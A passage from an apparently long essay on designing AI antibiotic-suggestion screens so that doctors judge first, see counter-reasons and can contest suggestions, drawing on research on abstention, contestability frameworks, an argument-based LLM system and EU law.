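4. The remaining words, then details of the data and the model.

They did not test this design, and their argument for it needs correcting before it suits a hospital. They suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback that hides possible errors at first, because it lets users form a workable idea of the system. On the antibiotic screen, the doctor most needs to see the possible errors. If the first layer gave only the reason for drug A, more doctors would accept the suggestion, because the old kidney test would be one click away and many would never click. The first layer should therefore show the main reason against the drug as well as the main reason for it. Local resistance figures and the details of the ranking can go in a later layer.

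### Withholding the suggestion

A system can also abstain from making a suggestion, usually when it is least certain. Suppose it would make 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and the 200 least certain include 60 of the wrong ones. Withholding those 200 lowers the error rate of the suggestions shown from 10% to 5%. But doctors also lose 140 correct suggestions and have to decide alone in cases that are probably harder than average. They also still see the 40 errors that the system makes with confidence, perhaps because of an outdated resistance table.

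Abstention can also change how people treat the suggestions they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then switch. The AI advised one group on every decision but withheld its advice from the other group on two of the middle four. On the last two decisions, it advised everyone to pick a different option from the one they had chosen. The table shows how often they switched to the option it advised.

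| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people who considered themselves experts and those who did not, although the drop among the latter was not significant on its own. Responses varied with how expert people believed they were, but their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

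Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted it. When their first answer was poor, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice accepted it 61% of the time before it first did so and 67% afterwards. The second group also reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues offer this as the explanation, but they estimate that it accounts for 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the difference needs another explanation.

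Needless contradiction may have annoyed the experts who always got advice. Where advice was withheld from others, these experts' AI twice recommended the other of two good options, even to people who had already picked a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found that the number of disagreements did not predict later acceptance, but with so few experts they could have missed a moderate effect.

All the advice in the experiment was good, so higher acceptance could not do harm. On the antibiotic screen, some suggestions would be wrong, and an experienced doctor who had become more receptive might accept those more often too. The AI also withheld its advice at random, although participants had read that it advised when its input would help. In real use, a missing suggestion would carry information, which doctors could misread. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias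 Overall* describes a trial in which clinicians undertreated more patients when the system withheld predictions, perhaps because they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The screen should therefore show why there is no suggestion, for instance "No suggestion: too few similar patients".

### What specialists want to know, and when

Before the think-aloud sessions, Sivaraman and colleagues followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. When a guideline settled the matter, as with the first treatment for suspected sepsis, physicians in the two studies wanted the AI only to confirm that they were following it. They welcomed new information on decisions where good doctors disagree, such as how much fluid to give or when to stop a drug.

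For these harder decisions, the physicians asked for concrete figures from similar patients, which one of them called "true data". They paid attention to unusual features of a case, but typical features didn't visibly influence any of them. Several wanted to form their own impression before the screen highlighted anything. One physician would consider an odd heart rate only on a second look, if the patient wasn't improving.

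In four cases, a physician also dropped a plan after learning that hardly any peers had chosen it. Sivaraman and colleagues consider such information promising because it can make doctors more open to alternatives. This is a reason not to keep peer counts off the screen altogether. But the study didn't measure whether the new plans were better, and a doctor with an unusual patient may be right to choose a plan that hardly anyone else does. The counts also came from hospital records of treatment given without this AI, so unlike "87% of users accepted this", they recorded judgements made independently of its suggestions.

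### A sequence for a specialist

The following sequence for the antibiotic screen combines parts of these designs. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Case data. The doctor sees the symptoms, test results with their dates, allergies and current drugs. The screen doesn't yet name a drug or highlight a finding.
2. Provisional judgement. The doctor picks drug B and marks their confidence as low, medium or high. "Wait for the culture" and "ask a colleague" are on the same list as the drugs, so that the screen doesn't turn every case into a choice of drug.
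3. Suggestion. Drug A appears beside the doctor's choice.
4. Main reason and main counter-reason. The screen reads "A costs less and works about as often here" and "A can build up if the kidneys are weak; last test five months ago". The doctor orders a kidney test and keeps drug B for now.
5. Full evidence on request. One click opens the local samples, the results in similar patients and the ranking without the price.
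6. Endorsements and peer counts, last or never. A specialist panel's review of this drug for this kind of patient can go here, as can a count of independent choices. A general badge or a count of acceptances should not appear at all.

The doctor's confidence helps to sort the disagreements. If a doctor is highly confident in drug B and the system ranks drug A far ahead, one of them probably has information that the other lacks, so the case is worth reviewing. If the doctor has little confidence in drug B, they can rely mainly on the reasons in step 4 to resolve the disagreement.

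When the doctor and the system agree, the suggestion needs less review time, but the interface should still show the reason against it. Both may have relied on the same old kidney test, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the patient's kidneys are healthy.

Even with this sequence, judging first may lead the doctor to defend drug B against a better suggestion. Calling the first choice provisional, and leaving it out of any performance review, should make it easier to change.

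### When to shorten it

In an emergency, the doctor should see the suggestion or the guideline immediately. An intensive care physician told Sivaraman and colleagues that delaying sepsis treatment is probably much worse than overtreating at first. The screen can still block a drug that the patient is allergic to. The full sequence can follow when the culture results arrive and the doctor has time to reconsider the drug.

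Routine cases rarely justify six steps either. In the example with 1,000 suggestions, 30% of the 200 least certain are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 800. Both thresholds calculated from the meal experiment (21% and 8%) lie between these error rates. A hospital could therefore ask for a first judgement in the uncertain cases and show the suggestion with its two reasons straight away in the others. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend forced steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The hospital should also ask for a first judgement where an error would be especially dangerous, such as in patients with kidney failure, even if the system is confident.

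Shortening the sequence also keeps it from becoming a habit. A first judgement changes the outcome only when it differs from the suggestion, which is uncommon with a good system. After enough cases where it made no difference, a busy doctor will enter whichever drug is at the top of the list, mark "medium" confidence and move on to the suggestion. The screen then has the same effect as one that shows the suggestion first, but takes longer to use. The experiments can't show how soon this happens, because the meal and finance tasks each took about 15 minutes. However, Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found an AI so tiring that they stopped using its input.

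Doctors have more reason to take the first judgement seriously if their choice becomes a draft prescription. They can sign the draft as soon as the suggestion matches it, and they have to correct it if they were careless. The hospital can check the logs to see whether this is enough. If doctors enter their first judgement in two seconds, choose the same drug for every patient or nearly always switch to the suggestion, the step has become a formality, and the hospital should require it in fewer cases.

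## Building a way to contest a suggestion

If a doctor rejects a system's suggestion of drug A and prescribes drug B, the system will still suggest drug A for the next similar patient. The suggestion will change only if the doctor's objection reaches someone who can correct the record or the ranking.

In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues were designing software that analysed recordings of counselling sessions and scored the therapist on qualities such as empathy. Therapists can learn from such scores, but supervisors can also use them to judge staff, and some scores will be wrong. Hirsch and colleagues therefore proposed contestability as a principle for designing systems that evaluate human behaviour.

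One proposal for tools that score therapy sessions is to introduce them in phases, starting with expert users who can report errors. Users should be able to trace a summary score back to the parts of the session that produced it. They also need training, human mentors to help them question the system, and a way to record disagreements with single scores and with patterns across many. A therapist with a low empathy score could then find the passage that lowered it and point out that the long silence there was deliberate.

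In 2019, Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli extended the idea to the professions. They argued that explanations alone leave professionals as passive recipients of a system's output, and that professionals should be able to question and reshape their tools as they work. This is an argument about professional responsibility rather than an experimental finding, but it fits the doctor, who is answerable for a prescription and so has a strong claim to influence the software that suggests it.

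*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research published from 2016 to 2021 and identifies five features that make a system contestable. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the antibiotic screen.

| Feature | On the antibiotic screen |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second program checks each suggestion, and a pharmacist reviews disagreements |
| Interactive controls | The doctor can correct the data, add context or override the suggestion |
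| Explanations | The screen gives the reasons for the ranking and shows how to dispute it |
| Requests for human review | The doctor or patient can ask a person to reconsider |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can see how the system was built and how often it is wrong |

The safeguard works only if the second program can make different mistakes. If both programs use the same outdated resistance table, they will both suggest the same wrong drug. Alfrink and colleagues add six practices for the people who build and run the system, from involving affected groups early to monitoring by outside bodies. They call the framework preliminary and did not test whether systems built this way make fewer errors.

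### The doctor's objection and the patient's

The therapist in Hirsch's example was both the professional using the tool and the person it evaluated. With the antibiotic screen, these roles belong to different people, who object at different times.

The doctor objects before the decision, while the patient usually objects afterwards and may not know that software suggested the drug. Patients therefore need to be told that it did and how to object. According to Alfrink and colleagues, they should also be able to get a new decision, a reversal or compensation, and to have someone else represent them.

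An objection after the decision may come too late. If a patient doesn't remember an old allergic reaction until the third day of treatment, they have already taken the drug. The easiest improvement may be for the doctor to ask, "Have you ever reacted badly to an antibiotic?" before prescribing, so that the patient can correct the record while it can still help.

### Rival definitions

Alfrink and colleagues call a system contestable if it is open to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. Huang and Grote (2026) consider this definition too broad in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* because it mixes two questions. Whether a hospital should use a system at all is a matter for experts with data on many patients, while a patient wants to know whether one decision was wrong. They call a decision contestable if the person affected receives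 information that can support a demand to withdraw it.

Huang and Grote's narrower definition makes it easier to say what someone must receive, but it doesn't require a reply to their complaint. A hospital could provide excellent evidence, ignore the complaint that follows and still meet the definition. Huang and Grote also set aside cases in which a person makes the final decision, which they consider more complicated. The antibiotic screen is such a case, since the doctor decides and may misuse a good suggestion or make up for a bad one.

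Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the decision-maker's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with characteristics x will repay, and let τ be the lowest probability the bank accepts. The right decision on that information is to lend if

p(x) > τ

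The bank knows neither side of this perfectly. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the person, x̃, so it actually lends if

p̂(x̃) > τ

The two decisions can differ because either the model or the record is wrong. Even if both are accurate, the bank may refuse someone who would have repaid, because x leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this last error the strongest ground for contesting a decision, although nobody can observe at the time whether the person would have repaid.

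### Why an explanation may give no ground for challenge

A bank might tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. It helps the applicant get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse. But it gives the applicant no reason to think the refusal was wrong, because any system with a cut-off can produce such a sentence for people just below it, including those it rightly refused.

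The applicant might reply that someone earning $5,000 more is nearly the same and should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, even if the applicant is right, the model's mistake may have been approving the other person's loan rather than refusing the applicant's. Some cut-offs are also legitimate. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with the same finances because the law treats them differently.

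They reach a similar result for LIME, a method that estimates how each characteristic pushes the output up or down for people similar to the applicant. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raised the chance of approval. That would be odd, and would suggest that the model's probabilities are wrong for some people in this group. But most models are wrong about someone, so the applicant still can't say that this refusal was a mistake.

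Some counterfactuals give a person grounds to contest a decision because they involve a characteristic that should never have mattered. Huang and Grote's example is "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." Other counterfactuals give grounds only when combined with further facts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected after personality tests. To contest the decision, he needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his disorder explained the results and had little bearing on how well he would do the job.

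The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, and leave discrimination to other researchers. Huang and Grote include discrimination and require only enough evidence to trigger a review. They call these the overturn standard and the triggering standard.

The decision-maker may not show a useful counterfactual even where one exists. Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and a company can pick a harmless one about work experience. The number to check grows quickly because a model may treat people differently only for a combination of characteristics, such as being neither white nor male. With k yes-or-no characteristics that shouldn't matter, a complete check needs 2ᵏ − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

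Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own what-if questions on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. The number of questions has to be limited, since enough answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. They accept that case workers cost money.

Some errors have a much simpler remedy. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the error, but the bank could show her the record and ask whether it is right.

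### Evidence that gives better grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

- Incorrect data. The person shows that the record is wrong and that the model would have decided differently with the right data.
- Overruling evidence. The person supplies a relevant fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay.
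- Conflicting models. Developers can usually build many models that fit the data equally well, and these may disagree about a particular person.

Suppose a hospital could have chosen any of ten equally good models, and for one patient seven suggest drug A and three suggest drug B. Whichever drug is right, at least three models are wrong, so a hospital that picked its model at random had at least a 30% chance of getting a wrong suggestion for this patient. In general, the chance of error is at least as large as the share of models in the minority.

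The split between the models is a good reason to review the suggestion but a weak one to overturn it, because it doesn't show which group is right. Without other evidence, the doctor should still lean towards the drug that seven models chose. It is better to treat such conflicts under Huang and Grote's triggering standard.

Overruling evidence has a stronger theoretical basis. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses all the available evidence optimally will, on average, make no more errors with extra information than without it. But people choose what to submit, and an applicant has no reason to mention a second loan that the bank doesn't know about. A reviewer should treat the new facts as selected by one side and ask for the information that would normally accompany them.

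### From an objection to an answer

The doctor should first be able to say what is wrong with the suggestion. A single "dispute" button would send a report of a missing allergy and a complaint about drug prices to the same inbox, although different people have to deal with them.

| What the doctor disputes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "He had a rash after a related drug in 2019" | The ward pharmacist, who corrects the allergy record |
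| Rule | "The ranking ignores allergies to related drugs" | The supplier, together with the hospital's safety lead |
| Relevance | "She caught this infection abroad, so local resistance figures don't apply" | An infection specialist |
| Goal | "Price shouldn't put A first for someone this ill" | The committee that sets the hospital's drug policy |

The first and third rows correspond to incorrect data and overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' scheme. The fourth has no equivalent there, since the scheme takes the decision-maker's aims as given. It needs its own category because we can't determine by calculation whether price should count.

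Next, the doctor gives a reason. One line of free text is enough, and the category already makes objections easy to count. The prescription should go through first, so the patient doesn't wait while the doctor types. The reason field should also appear after a sample of acceptances, since showing it only after refusals would discourage doctors from refusing.

The system then recomputes the suggestion. With the old reaction entered, the screen might read, "Drug A moves from first to last. Drug B is now first." If nothing moves, the doctor learns that the system doesn't use this fact, which may be a fault in the rule. The correction should stay provisional until the pharmacist has checked it, because other staff rely on the allergy record. The system should also log every recalculation, since a doctor could otherwise keep changing the inputs until the drug they preferred came first.

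To investigate an objection, reviewers need to see what the doctor saw. Alfrink and colleagues recommend storing the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules for each output. Without these records, an update can make an earlier error impossible to reproduce. The next doctor to open the patient's file should see any unresolved objection and the reason for it.

The reply has to come from someone with the power to change the outcome. Alfrink and colleagues also warn that human review protects nobody if the reviewer has no information beyond what the system provided. The pharmacist, for example, should be able to telephone the other hospital. The reply should also address the specific objection, which "Thank you for your feedback" doesn't do. A reply to the second row of the table might be, "You are right. From Tuesday, the ranking will exclude drugs related to a recorded allergy.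 We found four other patients affected and have told their doctors." A refusal should be just as specific. Each category of objection needs a deadline, from an hour for a suspected allergy to a month for drug policy.

Finally, the doctor should learn how the case turned out. If a culture shows that drug A would have worked, the doctor learns that this kind of objection is less reliable than it seemed. The hospital can test the whole process by entering known errors for fictional patients and measuring how long each takes to come back corrected.

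### User controls in consumer recommenders

People who dislike what a video app recommends have usually had only broad controls, such as clearing their history or switching personalisation off. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed more specific controls and placed them in a mock-up of TikTok.

Sliders let users set how much each of five kinds of data counted: demographics, searches, behaviour such as likes and viewing time, stated interests, and social connections. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most to its selection, and roughly how much. Another setting let users favour recent or long-term behaviour, and a diary showed how actions such as skipping a video had changed later recommendations.

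Wu and colleagues walked 19 people through the design and interviewed them. They report that the features helped participants understand how their actions shape recommendations and helped build trust in the system. This is useful evidence that people can make sense of such controls. But the mock-up had no working recommender, so the study can't show whether the sliders would have improved recommendations.

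Greater trust is also a risky measure of how well a control works. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Designers should therefore check that moving a slider changes the feed as its label describes. The icons in Wu and colleagues' design would help, because a user who turned demographics down should see fewer videos selected on that basis.

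A slider lets users change the output without giving a reason or waiting for a reply. That suits entertainment, where users are the authority on their own taste and a bad setting affects nobody else. Doctors aren't the authority on which bacteria resist drug A, so a slider for the weight of resistance data would let them change a suggestion without showing that anything was wrong with it. Letting doctors adjust the system's goals is easier to defend. They could exclude price, for example, and see the ranking on medical grounds alone.

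### Contesting an argument

A system is easier to challenge if its output consists of arguments that users can attack separately. One way to build it gives each option a starting value between 0 and 1, called a base score. Each argument for or against the option has a strength on the same scale, and a formula combines them. Under a rule called DF-QuAD, if the support s is stronger than the attack a, the option's final strength is

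base + (1 − base) × (s − a)

and if the attack is stronger, it is

base − base × (a − s)

If the two are equal, the base score stands.

Suppose drug A has a base score of 0.5. The argument that the drug works against most local bacteria supports it with strength 0.8, and the argument that it can build up in weak kidneys attacks it with strength 0.4. Drug A's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70.

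The doctor now points out that this patient caught the infection abroad, where other bacteria are common. This attacks the supporting argument, not the drug. If the attack has a strength of 0.625, the same rule reduces the support from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.3. The kidney argument is now stronger than the supporting one, and drug A's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Anyone who disagrees with this result can identify which number to dispute.

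When several arguments are on the same side, DF-QuAD combines their strengths v₁, v₂ and so on as

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

This treats each argument as if it added something new. If a designer entered "87% of users accepted this" as a second supporting argument with a strength of 0.5, support would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and drug A from 0.70 to 0.75. The increase would be unjustified if those users had accepted the drug only because of its ranking. In an argument-based system, the doctor could at least see this argument and remove it.

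*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system whose suggestions users can contest. A language model reads treatment guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each treatment, giving each argument a strength and the conditions under which it applies. For a particular patient, the system drops the arguments whose conditions aren't met and combines the rest into a score using a method called DF-QuAD. If a user corrects an argument, the system uses the corrected version for every later patient to whom it applies. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability, as opposed to fixing one case at a time.

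Researchers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each of the 3,240 patient-treatment combinations "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". One version of ArgEval matched 80.1% of these labels.

Dejl and colleagues then contested the system's output for a single patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy too high. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about the radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two pieces of patient data, so that the system would detect when a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, made surgery unsuitable. Across all 360 patients, the match rate rose to 87.8%, which meant about 250 more correct labels. A measure of how well the system ranked the treatments rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

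One objection produced a large improvement, but the test made this easier to achieve. The patients differed in only five respects, and a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, so one correction could help 120 patients at once. Real patients vary far more. The researchers also made the changes themselves and deliberately chose a version with moderate performance, which left room for improvement. The same language model had already matched 87.8% when it was simply asked to score each treatment.

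The match rate is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 counts as a match for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended". If the ranges include their end points, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label without helping anyone choose between treatments.

The test also doesn't show what happens when an objection is mistaken. A doctor who wrongly lowers the strength of a good argument would make the suggestions worse for every later patient the argument applies to. A hospital should therefore apply the doctor's change to the current patient at once, but to everyone else only after a specialist has reviewed it and someone has rerun old cases to see which suggestions it changes.

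### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that disputes take time. Suppose 100 doctors each see 50 suggestions a day and dispute 2% of them. Each doctor makes one dispute a day, which might take a minute. But the hospital receives 100 disputes a day, and at five minutes each they take more than eight hours to answer, which is a full-time job for a pharmacist. If the hospital won't pay for that, doctors will get no replies and will stop objecting. Grouping similar disputes saves much of the work. If 60 of the 100 concern the same outdated resistance table, one correction resolves all 60.

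Persuasive cues may also deter people from objecting. When a suggestion carries the specialists' badge and the 87% line, pressing "dispute" can feel like telling senior colleagues that they are wrong. This is plausible but unproven, because the experiments on cues described earlier measured acceptance or opinions, not formal objections. A hospital can find out by counting disputes as well as acceptances when it tests its cues. Until then, it should make disputing as quick as accepting.

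Users will sometimes dispute correct advice. Suppose doctors dispute 40% of wrong suggestions and 5% of right ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, 1,000 suggestions produce 80 justified disputes and 40 mistaken ones. If it is right 95% of the time, they produce 20 justified disputes and about 48 mistaken ones. As the system improves, a larger share of disputes are mistaken, and reviewers may start dismissing them all. Using two standards of evidence helps. A dispute that raises a serious possibility of error should get a reply, but changing the ranking for other patients should require much stronger evidence.

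The hardest objection is that institutions may ignore challenges. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI, including lawsuits, protests and complaints. It found that institutions denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted who could complain, defended the system as the best choice, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest.

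After a wrong prescription, a hospital could blame its software supplier, and the supplier could point out that the doctor pressed "accept". Workday, whose software screens job applicants, similarly argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions, but the court rejected this argument. When a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to accuse a pregnant woman of a crime she hadn't committed, the police chief blamed poor investigative work by his officers. The hospital's contract with the supplier should settle in advance who answers each kind of objection and how quickly.

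Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a change either. In Idaho, people whose care budgets had been cut challenged the state's formula, which the state claimed was a trade secret. They argued that they'd had no fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they got the state to commit to replacing the formula, but it still hadn't fully done so in 2026. A hospital should therefore keep an objection open until someone has checked the corrected suggestion on the screen, rather than close it when a manager agrees.

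Other institutions gave in to objections within a year. The UK government withdrew an algorithm that had set school exam grades, and Stanford University withdrew one that had allocated COVID-19 vaccines. Pi and colleagues point out that in these cases the harm was obvious, the responsible institution was easy to identify and a cheap alternative existed. Hospitals can arrange such an alternative in advance. If doctors can go back to a printed guideline for a week, the hospital can switch off a faulty ranking while somebody repairs it.

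The study can't show how often institutions ignore challenges. Its cases come from news coverage, an incident database and earlier research, so it leaves out complaints that a clerk settled quickly and those that people abandoned unnoticed.

### What EU law requires

Five EU rules concern whether people can oversee, understand or contest automated suggestions. A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027.

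| Rule | Whom it protects | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | People subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People affected by high-risk systems | A design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
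| AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by decisions based on most of the listed high-risk uses | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | The main criteria behind recommendations, and any options for changing them | 17 February 2024; earlier for the largest platforms |
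| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Users of very large platforms and search engines | At least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling | Late August 2023 for the first services designated |

The GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions of this kind, but allows them where a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. The safeguards in the table apply to the first two cases, and an authorising law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital where doctors accept nearly every suggestion may therefore fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs each decision.

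In the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result from their data. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may also have a right to ask what-if questions and to learn how much the results of equally good models differ in their case. This is a reasonable reading of a right that would otherwise be hard to use, but the ruling doesn't establish it.

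Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. It lets them reject an output but does not entitle them to a response when they do.

The date for Article 86 is less certain than the others. The article was not postponed, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them were postponed, so people will probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

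The Digital Services Act does more to help users control recommendations than to help them contest one. Under Articles 27 and 38, users can read the criteria and choose a feed without profiling, but neither article entitles anyone to an answer about a particular recommendation. Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several versions of a recommender to let users switch between them easily, but it doesn't require platforms to offer more than one, and it exempts small companies.

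These rules would do little to help doctors contest suggestions on the antibiotic screen. It isn't an online platform, and Article 22 is unlikely to apply as long as doctors actually make the decisions. Software that suggests treatments will often count as a medical device, which would put it under Article 14 from August 2028 but usually outside Article 86. A doctor who reports that the ranking ignores related allergies would have no right to an answer under any of the five rules, so the hospital has to promise one itself.
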